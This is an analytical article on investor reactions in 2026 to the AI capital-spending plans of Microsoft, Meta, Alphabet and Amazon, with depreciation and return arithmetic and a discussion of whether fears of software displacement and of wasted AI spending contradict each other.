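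Azure's 39% growth was fast for a business of its size, but investors had hoped for slightly faster growth and slightly less spending. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, raised this on the earnings call and asked what return managers expected. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that Azure's growth partly reflects how Microsoft divides up scarce chips. Some go to its Copilot products and researchers, and Azure's customers get the rest. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the graphics chips that came online in the previous two quarters. This is only modestly reassuring, because Azure had grown by 39% anyway and Hood did not say how far above 40% growth would have been.

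Microsoft's backlog of contracted revenue had more than doubled to $625 billion, with about 45% of it from OpenAI. The rest grew by 28%, so OpenAI accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, told Hood that everyone was concerned about this exposure. Hood pointed to the other $350 billion or so, which is spread across many customers and industries, and called OpenAI a great partnership.

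Meta (2026) published its results the same evening. It planned capex of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up 59% to 87% from $72.2 billion in 2025. But Meta also forecast its fastest quarterly revenue growth in more than four years, according to *Microsoft’s $381 Billion Rout Exposes Dark Side of the AI Binge*, and its shares had their best day since July.

Meta's business was already growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that fourth-quarter revenue rose 24% to $59.9 billion, above the $58.4 billion analysts had expected. Nearly all of it was advertising. Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each, which together account for the growth. The results don't show how much of this growth came from AI.

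Meta also told investors that it expected operating income, which is profit before interest and tax, to be higher in 2026 than the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025, even with expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion. That would require revenue of at least $245 billion to $252 billion, an increase of 22% to 26%. In effect, Meta was telling investors that higher sales would cover the extra costs in the same year.

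That promise was about profit, and Meta's cash position was weaker. Its free cash flow had fallen from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025, its long-term debt had doubled to $58.7 billion, and it had bought back no shares in the fourth quarter. The shares slipped 3% on the Friday and, Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported, were 13% below their high by mid-February.

When Alphabet reported earnings on 4 February, it said it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, about double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Analysts had expected about $115 billion on average, according to LSEG data cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). This was the biggest surprise of the earnings season, yet Alphabet's shares fell only 0.55% the next day. Over the year, Google Cloud's revenue had grown by 48% and its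 operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) had risen from 17.5% to 30.1%.

Other companies' shares reacted more strongly to Alphabet's plan than Alphabet's own did. *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (Randewich, 2026) reported that Microsoft fell 5% and Oracle 7% on the same day. One possible reason is that a company's spending forces its rivals to spend more to keep up, without giving them any of the revenue. But fear of disruption was also pushing down software shares that week, so Alphabet's plan can't fully explain these falls.

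On 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced the largest spending plan, about $200 billion for the year. It had spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025, and analysts had expected about $150 billion for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, had grown by 24%, its fastest rate in 13 quarters. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said he expected a "strong long-term return on invested capital", but did not say when he expected it.

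Amazon's shares fell about 9% during Friday's trading, Virginia Business' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) reported, and closed 5.55% lower. The S&P 500 gained almost 2% that day, according to *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026), so Amazon trailed the market by more than 7 percentage points.

| Company | Recent capex | Plan or forecast | Growth in the quarter | Shares the next day |
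|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $37.5 billion in one quarter | Somewhat less in the following quarter | Azure 39% | −10% |
| Meta | $72.2 billion in 2025 | $115–135 billion in 2026 | Total revenue 24% | +10% |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion in 2025 | $175–185 billion in 2026 | Google Cloud 48% | −0.55% |
| Amazon | $131.8 billion in 2025 | About $200 billion in 2026 | AWS 24% | −5.55% |

Investors didn't sell in proportion to the spending. Alphabet's plan exceeded analysts' forecasts by more than half and Amazon's by a third, but Amazon's shares fell ten times as far. Alphabet's cloud business was growing twice as fast as Amazon's, and Alphabet had $73.3 billion of free cash flow in 2025 to absorb a mistake, compared with Amazon's $11.2 billion. Four companies are too few to prove that these differences explain the share price moves, and Microsoft fits the pattern badly because Azure was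 growing much faster than AWS. Josh Chastant, a portfolio manager at GuideStone Funds, which owned Microsoft shares, thought the results would have looked good in normal times. But Microsoft was spending so much, and investors had priced its shares for such near-perfect results, that a small disappointment was enough to make the shares fall.

Press reports from these weeks put the industry's planned spending at $500 billion to $700 billion. Randewich's figure of more than $500 billion predates Amazon's announcement. *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (Henderson, 2026) gives a later total of about $650 billion for the four companies. The midpoints for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon add up to $505 billion, which leaves about $145 billion for Microsoft, or roughly four times what it spent in its most recent quarter. The highest figure, close to $700 billion, includes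 Oracle, according to UBS's *CIO's view on the overall US equity market remains unchanged* (2026).

### How the spending reaches the accounts

A company pays for a server at about the time of delivery, but its accountants deduct the cost from profit over the years in which the server will be useful, through a yearly charge called depreciation. A company that is building quickly can therefore report rising profits while its cash runs down.

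In 2025, Amazon's operating income rose from $68.6 billion to $80 billion, but its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, mainly because it spent $50.7 billion more on property and equipment.

To see how much a year of spending would have to earn, suppose companies spend $600 billion at the start of a year on equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless. They pay the full amount at once, but depreciation lowers their profit by only $120 billion a year.

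If the equipment brings in $120 billion of cash a year after running costs, its owners get their money back by the end of the fifth year but earn nothing for the wait and the risk. The yearly amount that also gives them a return of *r* over *n* years is

cash needed per year = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Recovering $600 billion over five years with a 10% annual return takes about $158 billion a year. In the first year, $60 billion of that is the return and the other $98 billion pays back part of the original cost. That leaves about $502 billion to recover, so the next year's return is about $50 billion and more of the payment goes toward the cost, until the fifth payment covers what remains.

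Customers would have to pay much more than $158 billion, because data centers also need electricity, staff and repairs. If half of revenue remains as cash after these costs, the companies need about $317 billion in added revenue a year, before tax.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google had combined cloud revenue of about $105 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $420 billion at a yearly rate. (Microsoft's share includes subscriptions to its office software.) The $317 billion would add three quarters to that. Their cloud revenue was growing by about $93 billion a year, so it would take more than three years to grow by that much, and the equipment lasts only five. The comparison is a little harsh, because Meta and Alphabet also use their data centers to sell advertising, and better ads bring in revenue that doesn't count as cloud.

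The example is also too pessimistic because it treats all the assets as short-lived. Alphabet told analysts that about 60% of its investment goes on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment, and that a building can last 40 years or longer. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years and expects its longer-lived assets to support revenue for at least 15 years.

The table applies Alphabet's split to the same $600 billion, again with a 10% return and a 50% cash margin. The 20-year life is a rough average for the longer-lived part, since networking equipment wears out sooner than buildings.

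| Assumed life of the assets | Depreciation per year | Cash needed per year | Added revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years | $120 billion | $158 billion | $317 billion |
| Servers 5 years, the rest 20 | $84 billion | $123 billion | $246 billion |
| Servers 5 years, the rest 40 | $78 billion | $120 billion | $239 billion |
| Servers 3 years, the rest 20 | $132 billion | $173 billion | $346 billion |

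(Depreciation and cash needed are for the first years, while the original servers are still in use.)

Longer-lived buildings lower the required revenue by more than a fifth. Whether they last 20 years or 40 hardly matters, because money that arrives in 30 years is worth very little today. The life of the servers matters far more. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the companies need more revenue than in the original example, even with longer-lived buildings. A building also earns nothing without working servers, so its owner has to buy new ones to collect the later years' income.

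A server's useful life can differ from the period over which a company depreciates it. A company that depreciates its servers over six years reports higher profits at first than one that depreciates identical servers over four. The choice doesn't change how much cash the company spends, but it can postpone some of the expense. If the servers stop being useful after four years, the company has to deduct their remaining cost from profit at that point.

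All these figures cover a single year's spending. If the companies spend $600 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, depreciation is $120 billion in the first year, $240 billion in the second and $600 billion from the fifth onward. The pressure on profits therefore keeps growing for years after capex stops growing.

In early 2026, most of that pressure was still to come. Alphabet's depreciation rose by 38% in 2025 to $21.1 billion, but that was less than a quarter of its capital expenditure that year. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, warned analysts that depreciation would grow faster in 2026. Price-to-earnings ratios, which use reported profit, therefore made these companies' shares look cheaper than their cash flow did.

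### The UBS downgrade

On Tuesday, 10 February, the bank UBS lowered its recommendation on American technology shares from "attractive" to "neutral". In *Downgrading US information technology*, UBS estimated that capex would take almost 100% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. It put capex at up to $700 billion for the year, more than four times the level three years earlier, and said the companies were increasingly raising outside money to pay for it.

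The companies' reports make the estimate plausible. Microsoft generated $35.8 billion of cash from operations in its latest quarter, less than its $37.5 billion of capex. It still had $5.9 billion of free cash flow because some of that capex was for leased data centers that it did not pay for up front. For the other three companies, full-year figures show how much operating cash flow would have to grow in 2026 just to cover planned capex.

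| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Capex plan, 2026 | Growth in operating cash flow needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $139.5 billion | $11.2 billion | About $200 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | $164.7 billion | $73.3 billion | $175–185 billion | 6–12% |
| Meta | $115.8 billion | $43.6 billion | $115–135 billion | 0–17% |

Amazon's operating cash flow had grown by 20% in 2025. Another 20% would bring it to about $167 billion, still some $33 billion short of the company's planned spending. Meta's had grown by 27%, and the same growth again would cover even the top of its planned spending range. The average of almost 100% doesn't show that Amazon was almost certain to run short of cash while other companies could probably avoid it.

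Big Tech's spending was only part of UBS's reasoning for the downgrade, although news reports presented the downgrade as a verdict on that spending. UBS's first reason was that capex growth would probably slow, which it thought could improve investors' view of the companies doing the spending but hurt some of their suppliers. The other two reasons were uncertainty about software companies and the high prices of hardware shares, which traded at 27.7 times expected earnings, compared with a ten-year average of 20.

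The technology sector that UBS downgraded also excludes three of the four big spenders. The S&P 500 classifies Alphabet and Meta as communication services and Amazon as consumer discretionary, and UBS recommended both sectors in the same note. The bank kept its "attractive" view of AI as an investment theme and expected capital spending to rise further over the longer term. It questioned how fast the spending could grow and who would gain from it, but did not tell clients that the money was wasted.

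### The fund manager survey

In its monthly survey, Bank of America asks professional investors whether companies are investing too much or too little. It usually reports the answer as a net percentage, which is the share who say "too much" minus the share who say "too little".

*For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 a net 20% of investors surveyed said companies were investing too much. Investors had not, on balance, taken that view since August 2005. The question covered companies in general, but Bank of America attributed the change to the size of the AI capital spending boom and how companies were financing it.

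In the survey taken between 6 and 12 February 2026, the share of respondents who said that companies were overinvesting was higher, at about 35%, the most in two decades of data, according to Henderson. The newsletter atranicapital (2026), in *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey*, gives this as a net figure, which would make it directly comparable with November's 20%. Cingari (2026), in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*, puts the share at "nearly a third". All three agree that it was a record.

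The view that companies were overinvesting had surfaced in the November survey and reached a new high in February. *'Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,' BofA says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as a first in the survey's history, which contradicts the November report.

The survey also asked what companies should do with their cash. The share of respondents who wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets, for example by paying off debt, rose from 26% in January to 35%. The share who wanted more capex fell from 34% to 20%, a large change for one month. The four earnings reports came out between the two surveys.

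Despite these worries, the same managers were more optimistic about markets than at any time since June 2021. They expected strong growth in company earnings and held only 3.4% of their funds in cash (Masoni, 2026, *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*).

These answers are more consistent than they first seem. Managers had moved money out of technology and into energy, materials and consumer staples. The net share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark fell from 19% to 5% in a month. Someone who thinks Amazon is overspending can still expect good years for oil companies and food producers, and some of Amazon's $200 billion in spending will become other companies' sales.

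When asked for the most likely source of a credit crisis, 30% of the managers chose the hyperscalers' AI spending, second only to private equity and private credit at 43%. Few would have worried about this a few years earlier, when these companies easily paid for their data centers with their own cash.

### The case for the spending

The companies answered that they could not build fast enough to meet demand. Hood said that demand for Azure continued to exceed supply. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected the company to be short of computing capacity throughout 2026, even after doubling capex. Google Cloud's backlog had grown by 55% in one quarter, to $240 billion. Amazon had buyers for all the capacity of its Trainium2 AI chips and expected commitments for nearly all of the next generation by mid-year.

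This is good evidence that the equipment was in use, but weaker evidence about the return on the 2026 spending, because much of the capacity it paid for would open later. Pichai said the supply available in 2026 depended mostly on investments from earlier years. The spending that worried investors in February would provide capacity for 2027 and beyond, when rivals' new data centers would also be open.

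Contracts reduce this risk. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked Hood how investors could be comfortable when Microsoft spread the cost of its servers over six years but its contracts lasted two and a half years on average. Hood replied that the average was misleading because it included short software subscriptions. She said many of the graphics chips Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and that its largest customers' contracts covered all of it.

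If so, Microsoft has largely passed to its customers the risk that demand for those chips disappears before they wear out, but has taken on the risk that a customer can't pay. The risk of nonpayment matters most with OpenAI, whose commitments came to about $280 billion and which depends on outside investors for much of its money.

Shortages of power and land also limit how far companies can overbuild. Hood said Microsoft secures land, power and buildings first, then installs processors when a site is ready. Waiting to buy processors is sensible because they lose value faster than the rest, and a company that can't get a grid connection has little reason to stockpile them.

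But scarcity also raises prices. Hood warned that rising memory prices would increase capex, and Ashkenazi cited component prices as one reason Alphabet's total could vary. Some of the extra spending would therefore cover higher prices rather than add computing power. That raises the revenue needed for a given return, and if prices fall, a rival that builds later gets the same capacity for less.

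Bank of America forecast $1.2 trillion of AI capex by 2030, and supporters of the spending took this as a sign that the boom had years to run. A forecast like this is more useful to shareholders of chipmakers, which receive the money, than to shareholders of Amazon, which spends it. In the illustrative example, spending $1.2 trillion in one year would double the added revenue needed to about $630 billion a year, assuming everything lasted five years. The bank's European equity strategists were much less confident, and lowered semiconductor shares to "underweight" in February because they thought them vulnerable to cuts in AI capex. Its American strategists expected an "AI air pocket" later in the year.

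Profit margins are a better test of the companies' claims than backlogs or forecasts, because margins fall if depreciation and running costs grow faster than revenue. The early results were mixed. Google Cloud's margin rose sharply, as the spending's defenders would expect. AWS's operating income grew by 18%, more slowly than its revenue, so its margin slipped from about 37% to 35%. Microsoft's cloud gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from a year earlier to 67%, and the company forecast that its AI investments would lower it to 65% the next quarter. These businesses were still very profitable, and a two-point decline did not mean the investment had failed, but depreciation had only begun to catch up with the spending.

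Revenue from AI products was also growing quickly, but from a base that is hard to measure. Google's revenue from products built on its generative AI models rose by nearly 400% in a year, but that percentage means little without the dollar amount. Microsoft's paying Copilot users equaled only about 3% of its more than 450 million paid office software seats, which left much room to grow.

### Cash flow and sentiment later in 2026

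The European Central Bank found that free cash flow had turned negative at most of the US hyperscalers by November 2026. UBS's February estimate had been roughly right and, if anything, too optimistic. The plans announced that winter made a shortfall very likely only at Amazon, so spending must also have exceeded operating cash flow at companies that had looked able to cover it.

Investors who worried in February that AI would use up the companies' cash were therefore right. Negative free cash flow does not show that they were right about the return, because a good investment can also produce it before the returns arrive. In the illustrative example, the companies are $600 billion out of pocket on the first day even if the equipment later earns exactly the 10% they wanted. Negative cash flow does reduce the room for error, because a company that borrows to build data centers, rather than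 using its own cash, has to pay interest while it waits for customers.

Fund managers had largely stopped waiting for proof by then. In May they increased their shareholdings by the most in any month on record, and they held so much technology stock that the survey report listed selling it as a contrarian trade (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026). In August a net 56% held more shares than their benchmark, and cash was down to 3.5% (Jones, 2026).

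Investors regained confidence over the summer, but technology shares fell sharply again in the autumn. Neither the summer recovery nor the loss of confidence in February is good evidence of whether the spending will pay off. Servers bought in early 2026 and depreciated over six years will stay on Microsoft's books until early 2032, and the buildings that house them will stay for much longer.

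## Whether the two fears contradict each other

Several strategists argued in February 2026 that investors could not sensibly hold both fears. If AI is good enough to ruin software companies, businesses must be using it heavily, and data center owners should be doing very well. If the data centers are a waste of money, software companies have little to worry about.

### The charge of inconsistency

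Vivek Arya, a senior analyst at Bank of America, made the fullest version of the argument in a note on 3 February, the day of the steepest software losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense*, reported that Arya's team found the selling "internally inconsistent". The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors are selling the companies behind AI infrastructure because they expect weak returns on the spending.
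2. They are selling software companies because they expect businesses to adopt AI so widely that existing software becomes obsolete.
3. If businesses adopt AI that widely, the infrastructure must earn good returns.
4. So only one of these things can happen. In the note's words, "Both outcomes cannot occur at once."
5. So investors who sell both groups of shares are contradicting themselves.

Julia Wang of Nomura made the same point in the remark that Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted.

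Kriti Gupta, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, asked why the hyperscalers, the chipmakers and even the suppliers of raw materials had fallen too if new AI companies were going to disrupt the whole software industry. Gupta called this "broken logic" and concluded that investors were selling indiscriminately. On this view, AI could displace software only if someone kept paying for chips, electricity, cooling and grid connections.

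The argument that the two fears contradict each other assumes that if AI displaces established companies, those who build its infrastructure must profit. Its supporters mostly took this for granted. Lichtenberg came closest to stating it, writing that spending on AI cannot collapse if the technology is powerful enough to disrupt whole industries. But spending can continue for years without earning an adequate return.

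Arya was mainly defending chip shares. The argument works fairly well for Nvidia, which only needs the spending to continue, but less well for Amazon, which has to earn a return on it.

### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for software, and AI agents could do the same job with $150,000 worth of computing. If only one AI company can offer this, it can charge nearly $1 million. If five can, they will undercut each other until the price is perhaps $200,000. The software vendor loses $1 million either way. But with five competitors, the AI companies and data center owners together take in only $200,000, and the customer keeps the other $800,000.

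On those terms, replacing the entire application software market would bring in $84 billion a year, since Goldman Sachs's forecast implies the market was worth about $420 billion in 2025. In the earlier illustration, paying for just one year of data center spending would take $317 billion of added revenue a year. AI could therefore replace all application software and still bring in only about a quarter of the revenue needed to pay for that year of spending.

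Optimists answer that AI will replace much more than software. Dubach cites Alex Rampell of the venture capital firm a16z, who compares about $350 billion of spending on business software with about $6 trillion of white-collar services. If AI services sold for a fifth of the old price, they would have to replace roughly a quarter of those white-collar services to bring in $317 billion a year, which is a large share but not an absurd one.

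Customers may also use far more AI as it gets cheaper. After an 80% price cut, they would have to use five times as much for revenue to stay level. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel that show how far usage and revenue can diverge. Between June and July 2026, OpenAI's volume on Vercel nearly doubled in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), but the value of those tokens at published prices grew by only about 15%. The figures cover one platform over one month, so they are more a warning against relying on token counts than an estimate of demand.

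Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of value capture, the share of a technology's benefits that a company keeps as profit. David Teece argued in 1986 that inventors often lose out to firms that own the other things needed to sell an invention, such as factories or distribution networks. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarizes William Nordhaus's later estimate that innovators in the American economy since the Second World War have captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation, which is what an innovation is worth to everyone minus what it costs to provide. They get about 7% at first, and that share then shrinks.

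Nordhaus also calculated what would have justified share prices in the dot-com boom. In his example, productivity growth in the new economy rises from 5% to 15% a year, which at first adds about $75 billion of surplus a year. If entrepreneurs kept 90% of that surplus, the value of their companies would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase in the value of new economy shares between 1995 and 2000. Investors had, in effect, priced those shares as if entrepreneurs would keep nearly all the surplus.

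The 2.2% figure is a good reason to doubt that whoever builds AI will automatically get rich from it. But Nordhaus measured the extra profit from innovating, and a data center owner can earn an ordinary 10% return on its buildings and chips without any of that. So a small share for innovators doesn't mean the spending will fail, but it is a bigger problem for share prices that already assume unusually high returns.

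Teece's argument may even favor the hyperscalers, because they own the data centers and sales channels that AI companies need. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, with fees of about 16% on those sales. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, and it must pay roughly 80% of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. A cloud company can make money from these arrangements even if competition leaves Anthropic with little profit, as long as Anthropic can pay.

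Chipmakers may do better still. *AI uncertainty is rising, so is investor conviction* (The Star, 2026) said the hyperscalers' money was essentially flowing to semiconductor companies, which would gain a growing share of AI profits. By July, the hyperscalers' own shares had barely risen that year. The pattern reversed for a day on 14 September, when Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explained that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Gupta's list of companies that "should benefit" from disruption therefore includes businesses with opposite interests.

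### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations require

Peterson estimated how much revenue the two leading AI model companies would need to justify their valuations. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Anthropic's round in May valued it at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year.

The method works backwards from the valuation. Revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years, and Peterson looks for the rate at which the company's future free cash flow, in today's money, adds up to the valuation:

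valuation = sum over years 1 to 10 of [revenue × cash margin / (1 + r)^year] + [year-10 cash flow × (1 + g) / (r − g)] / (1 + r)^10

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate after year ten. The cash margin is the part of revenue left as free cash flow after taxes and investment. The last term applies the simple pricing formula for a share from year ten onward and discounts the result to today.

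Peterson's main case has a discount rate of 15%, a cash margin that rises from −10% to 25%, and revenue growth of 2% after year ten. OpenAI would then need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, after growing 49% a year for a decade. Its free cash flow that year would be about $330 billion. All later cash flows would be worth around $2.6 trillion at that point, or $640 billion discounted to today, which is three quarters of OpenAI's valuation.

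The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Discount rate | Cash margin by year ten | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

Together, the two companies would need $2.79 trillion a year in revenue in the main case and $733 billion in the most favorable one. Peterson compares these totals with a hypothetical $5 trillion of worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036, of which the companies would have to collect 56% in the main case or 15% in the favorable one. Subscriptions alone would not bring in enough, because even 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would yield only $52.8 billion a year at the prices Peterson uses.

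A 15% share for two market leaders seems quite possible, but only if prices don't fall much. The favorable case assumes they won't, since a company can't keep 40% of its revenue as cash in a price war. The 56% share looks very hard to reach. Neither case is a forecast. The companies could also earn money from advertising, drug royalties or stakes in other businesses.

The study bears on the contradiction argument because so much of the hyperscalers' expected revenue comes from these two customers. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog. AI models could displace a lot of software while their makers collect too little to honor their contracts, and the data center owners would then lose money even though AI works very well. But Peterson's figures are what the model companies need to justify their valuations, not what the hyperscalers need to earn a return. The model companies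 could disappoint their own shareholders and still pay their cloud bills.

### Timing

Dubach argues that if agents were already replacing business software at scale, the spending should already be earning enormous returns. He puts direct revenue from AI services at roughly $25 billion a year, against more than $400 billion of infrastructure spending. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought displacement had already happened, but most investors who sold software in February were worried about profits in later years, which make up most of a share's value.

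Adoption is also slow. Semafor's *Wall Street still doesn’t understand AI* reported that nearly every company building AI applications for businesses was sending engineers to its customers just to get the products running. Anthropic has since committed $100 million to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027, according to Peterson. Slow adoption gives software companies time to adapt, but it is expensive for data center owners because chips become obsolete whether or not anyone uses them.

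In the earlier example, $600 billion is spent on equipment that lasts five years. To earn a 10% return, the owners need $158 billion of cash a year if the money starts arriving in the first year. If customers are two years late, the owners need about $292 billion a year over the remaining three years. AI could still displace software in the 2030s, as investors feared, but the profits would go to whoever owned the next generation of chips.

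Companies might also build data centers faster than demand grows, which would lower the price of computing and, with it, their returns. Cheaper computing would make it easier for start-ups to undercut established software companies. In that case, the builders' poor returns would help cause the disruption, the opposite of what people assume when they call the two fears contradictory. Arya's team thought overbuilding unlikely because power and land are in short supply, but such shortages can end.

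Bank of America conceded in its note that AI was still "a tool, not a widespread product" and that turning it into commercial products would take several years. Lichtenberg pointed out that this slow timeline is a sensible reason to pay less for shares priced for years of rapid growth.

### Companies exposed to both fears

Microsoft sells Office subscriptions by the seat and is also one of the largest builders of data centers. Dubach noted that investors were punishing Microsoft for its spending and for the threat to its software at the same time, even though he thought it was the company best placed to earn a return on AI.

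An investor can reasonably hold both fears about the same company, even if only one can come true, because either could lower its value. Suppose a company is worth 100, half of it from software and half from its cloud business. If AI displaces software, the software half falls from 50 to 20, leaving the company worth 70. If AI spending fails, the cloud half falls from 50 to 30, leaving it worth 80.

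The company would be safe from displacement only if its cloud business grew in value by 60%, enough to make up the 30 that its software lost. Some of this gain is likely, because Azure rents computing power to AI companies. Investors who sold Microsoft in February were betting that the gain would not cover the loss.

### How exclusive outcomes can lower both prices

Even if displacement and failed spending exclude each other, as Arya assumes, investors who sell both groups are not necessarily confused. Nobody knew in February which outcome would occur, and a share price is roughly an average of what the share would be worth under each outcome, weighted by how likely investors think each one is.

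In a hypothetical example, a software company is worth 100, or 40 if AI displaces it. A hyperscaler is worth 100, or 60 if its spending is wasted.

| Outcome | Software company | Hyperscaler | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces the software company | 40 | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| The AI spending fails | 100 | 60 | 20% | 40% |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 70% | 20% |

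At first, the software company is worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100, or 94, and the hyperscaler is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100, or 92. Then investors raise their probability of each bad outcome to 40%, and the software company falls to 76 and the hyperscaler to 84. The two bad outcomes never happen together, but their probabilities add up to only 80%. Investors have become less confident in the comfortable outcome they roughly expected from 2023 to 2025, in which AI pays off and established companies carry on as before.

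The table leaves out a point that Arya and Gupta would insist on. If AI displaces software, the hyperscaler should be worth more than 100. If it would be worth 120, its price slips from 94 to 92 as the probabilities change, so both shares still fall. But if it would be worth more than about 127, its price should rise. The contradiction argument therefore holds only if displacement would be very profitable for hyperscalers, so the dispute is partly about how much they would gain.

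Romero (2026), in *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming*, agreed with Arya that the two trades conflict but denied that the selling was irrational. Lichtenberg replied similarly that the selling was a repricing of risk under uncertainty. The example supports both Romero and Lichtenberg.

It is less helpful for explaining a single day. The news on 2 and 3 February was that AI worked well. Investors were reacting to Anthropic's plugins, and Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, had just told analysts that AI was so good at writing and managing business software that many SaaS companies risked becoming irrelevant. News like that should make displacement more likely and failed spending less likely, so chip shares should have risen, but they fell. AI suppliers did get separate bad news a day later, when the chip designer Arm forecast less revenue than analysts expected, as Ford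 and Reinicke reported. But for the drop in chip shares on the day of Arya's note, the complaint seems largely right.

Analysts sometimes publish odds for mutually exclusive outcomes. In October 2026 Nomura put the chance of continued AI investment at about 75%, a slowdown at 20% and a financing failure at 5%, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Puts Odds of Continued AI Investment at 75% Despite Funding Strain* (2026). Charlie McElligott, a strategist at the same bank, was gloomier. He argued that investors would worry about the hyperscalers' cash if spending sped up and about demand for AI if it slowed down. *AI资本开支陷入两难*, a Chinese report by 鲍 on McElligott's note, explained that investors would sell AI shares in either case.

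Spending can't speed up and slow down at once, but McElligott's dilemma is another case where either outcome would be bad for prices. It can't be a reliable forecast, though. If investors were sure shares would be cheaper whatever happened, they would sell immediately, and the price would already be lower. The dilemma makes more sense as an explanation of why AI shares had just fallen.

### When the charge would succeed

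Prices can fall so far that no set of probabilities explains them. To find the probability of a bad outcome that a price implies, divide how far the price has fallen below full value by how much the company would lose if the outcome happened. If the outcomes exclude each other, the implied probabilities can't add up to more than 100%:

(software's fall / software's loss if displaced) + (hyperscaler's fall / hyperscaler's loss if spending fails) ≤ 100%

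Suppose software shares are 30% below full value and hyperscaler shares are 16% below. These figures are close to the actual declines of the iShares software fund, Microsoft and Amazon in the first half of February.

| | Severe outcomes | Milder outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's loss if AI displaces it | 60% | 40% |
| Implied probability of displacement | 50% | 75% |
| Hyperscaler's loss if spending fails | 40% | 25% |
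| Implied probability of failure | 40% | 64% |
| Total | 90% | 139% |

The prices make sense if the outcomes are severe. If the outcomes are milder, investors would have to think there was at least a 39% chance of displacement and failed spending happening together. In that milder case, the charge of contradiction would be correct if the two could not happen together.

The answer depends on how severe investors thought the bad outcomes would be, and their estimates varied widely. Someone who expected displaced software companies to lose 98% of their value, as BlackBerry did, would need only a 31% chance of displacement to justify a 30% fall. The chance would have to be much higher for someone who expected displaced companies to survive as smaller businesses.

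The test also has practical problems. Nobody can observe full value, and prices in 2025 presumably already included some chance of trouble, so measuring from the peak makes the implied probabilities too low. But investors may also have demanded a higher return on all risky technology shares, which lowers a company's value even if nothing bad happens to it. That would make the implied probabilities too high. In the earlier pricing table, adding one percentage point to the discount rate cut a share's price by 17%, enough to account for the hyperscalers' whole decline.

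Investors also disagree with one another. One group might be 80% sure of displacement and another 80% sure that the spending will fail. If both groups have equal influence on every share, prices will reflect a 40% chance of each outcome, though no single investor believes that. Averaging can't push the total above 100%. But if the first group sets the price of software shares and the second sets the price of hyperscaler shares, the implied probabilities add up to 160% without any investor contradicting themselves.

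Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, found evidence that disagreement of this sort distorts prices. They studied more than a million patents and found that, during bubbles, an innovation raises its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, even though their profits suffer. They attribute this to disagreement among investors about which firms will succeed. The years before 2026 looked somewhat similar, as AI companies' share prices soared and investors worried little about who would lose. If the comparison holds, part of the February selling may have been a late correction of both mistakes, overvaluing AI companies and ignoring the harm to their competitors, which would also lower both groups' shares.

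### Theories of technological revolutions

A single cause can also lower share prices in both groups. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which good news about a technology eventually lowers share prices across the economy.

In the model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will improve productivity. A few small companies try it while everyone watches. The rest of the economy switches over only if the expected improvement outweighs the cost and the risk. While the experiment is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. As an economy-wide switch becomes likely, everyone's wealth starts to depend on the technology. Owning many different shares no longer removes the risk, so investors demand a higher return.

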